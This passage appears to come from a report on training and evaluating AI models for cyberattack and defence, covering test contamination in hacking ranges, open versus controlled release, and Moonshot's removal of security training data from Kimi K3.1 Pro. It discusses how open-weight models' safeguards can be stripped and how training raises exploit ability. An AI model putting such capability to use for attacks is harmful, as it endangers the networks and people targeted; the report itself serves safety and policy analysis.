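Some of the poor performance may therefore be due to faults in the range rather than the training. Nyberg and colleagues also found that they had mistaken a malfunctioning attack program for successful defence in some early runs. They noticed only when a defender that did nothing performed just as well. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to check that the attacker worked. The same fault would have been worse during training, because the defenders would have learned that almost any action was effective.

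### Keeping training and test environments apart

A model may do well on a range it trained on because it has become better at hacking or because it remembers that range. The score doesn't show which, so the range is no longer a reliable test of that model's skill. Nyberg and colleagues point out that research on automated defence often tests an agent on the same problem it trained on. Such a test can show that the agent learned the task, but not that it could defend another network.

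Developers therefore reserve some environments for testing. Removing exact copies of test puzzles from the training set is the minimum. Zhuo and colleagues removed three puzzles from CTF-Dojo because the tests also included them. Cyber-Zero excluded every written solution from the competitions that the tests covered. This stricter rule is probably better, since puzzles from the same competition may share authors and tricks.

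Neither rule changes what was in Qwen3's training data before either project began, and that data may have included solutions to the test puzzles. Comparing the same model before and after the new training partly controls for this, but that training could also make the model better at using a solution it had partly memorized.

Networks assembled from parts are harder to split into training and test sets. RangeBench's 1,148 networks include each of its 287 attack paths at four sizes, so a random split would often put the same path in both sets. Even if all four sizes were kept together, the two sets could still share vulnerable components. The paths have 861 places for a vulnerable machine, but only 213 different components fill them, so each appears about four times on average. To test whether a model can exploit unfamiliar flaws, a developer would have to keep the flaws separate as well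 as the paths.

Information can also leak through the people who build the test. Nyberg and colleagues trained their defenders in a simulator. They wrote the rules for translating the range's alerts into the simulator's terms after watching a week of activity on the same range, with the same attacking program, and they acknowledge that this introduced some bias. The defenders might have received less useful information on a network nobody had studied in advance.

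Once an environment is public, evaluators can't control who trains on it. They can release a private environment for training later, but after many developers have trained on it, it can't become a clean test of their models again.

### Open, controlled or withheld

Training a model to find flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers, and say that their methods lower the technical barrier to training a capable hacking agent. They still made CTF-Dojo's code public, arguing that open research with suitable safeguards will strengthen defence overall.

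The risk of misuse depends on what a developer releases. A container holding an old puzzle gives an attacker little that wasn't already available. Recorded attacks can save someone the trouble of collecting them, and a trained model can carry out attacks itself. Publishing an environment is therefore usually easier to justify than publishing a model trained on it.

Supporters of open release argue that defenders need the best tools too. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, some security experts and open-source developers said the world would be safer if every defender could use it, according to Fortune (2026). Many organisations also want to run a model on their own machines rather than send private code to another company. The main objection is that a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it openly. The developer also can't monitor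 its use, and anyone can remove its safeguards.

Controlled release is meant to give defenders access without these risks. OpenAI offers some capabilities only through a programme for trusted users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. These measures depend on the company continuing to host the model. They also give the company a lot of power, since it decides who counts as a defender. A small charity with an old server may never apply for access, though it could benefit as much as a large bank.

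Withholding a model from almost everyone makes the most sense when nobody else has released anything comparable. Open models are already so useful for attacks that developers can no longer keep powerful hacking ability from malicious users, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, which attributes the same view to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That is a good reason not to rely on withholding models for long, but even a delay of a few months gives defenders time to find and fix flaws.

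A developer can also use training to help decide whether to release a model. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version on capture-the-flag challenges to estimate how dangerous outsiders could make it. The trained version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of cyber risk, and this contributed to the decision to release. Testing only the original model would not have shown what capabilities outsiders could add through training. But outsiders might later have better environments or spend more on training, so the estimate could easily be too low.

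### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to release an open model with less hacking ability. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release but kept the general programming tasks.

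Moonshot then compared the two versions on a private test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version had three attempts to develop a working exploit for each flaw, with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
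| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. This may understate the effect, because scores near 100% leave little room for differences, and the released version, which lacked the material, failed twice as many tasks as the version that kept it.

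General programming practice probably explains much of it. That would be a change from 2025, when Cyber-Zero reported that a 32B model trained for software engineering solved only about half as many hacking puzzles as an ordinary model of the same size. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever hacking ability K3 already had.

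The comparison is still unusually informative, because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safety measure. It suggests that removing attack material can somewhat reduce a model's hacking ability, but that developers can't rely on this to make a strong programming model harmless.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), but it didn't promise a harmless model. The company also argues that open models help organisations secure older software that gets little attention.

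AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports an outside test of the released Kimi model. On three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI didn't test the version without the removal, so the results don't show how much the removal affects attacks on whole networks.

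The result is consistent with Moonshot's rule, since stronger closed models already existed. But anyone with enough computing power can now run, without any safeguards, a model about as good at these attacks as the best public models were in June. Under this rule, open models can become as dangerous as closed ones after a delay of some months. Thinking Machines, an American company that also publishes open models, sets a higher standard. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that a developer should widen access in stages as the evidence supports it, and that keeping a model less dangerous than the most dangerous existing ones is important but not enough to justify a release.
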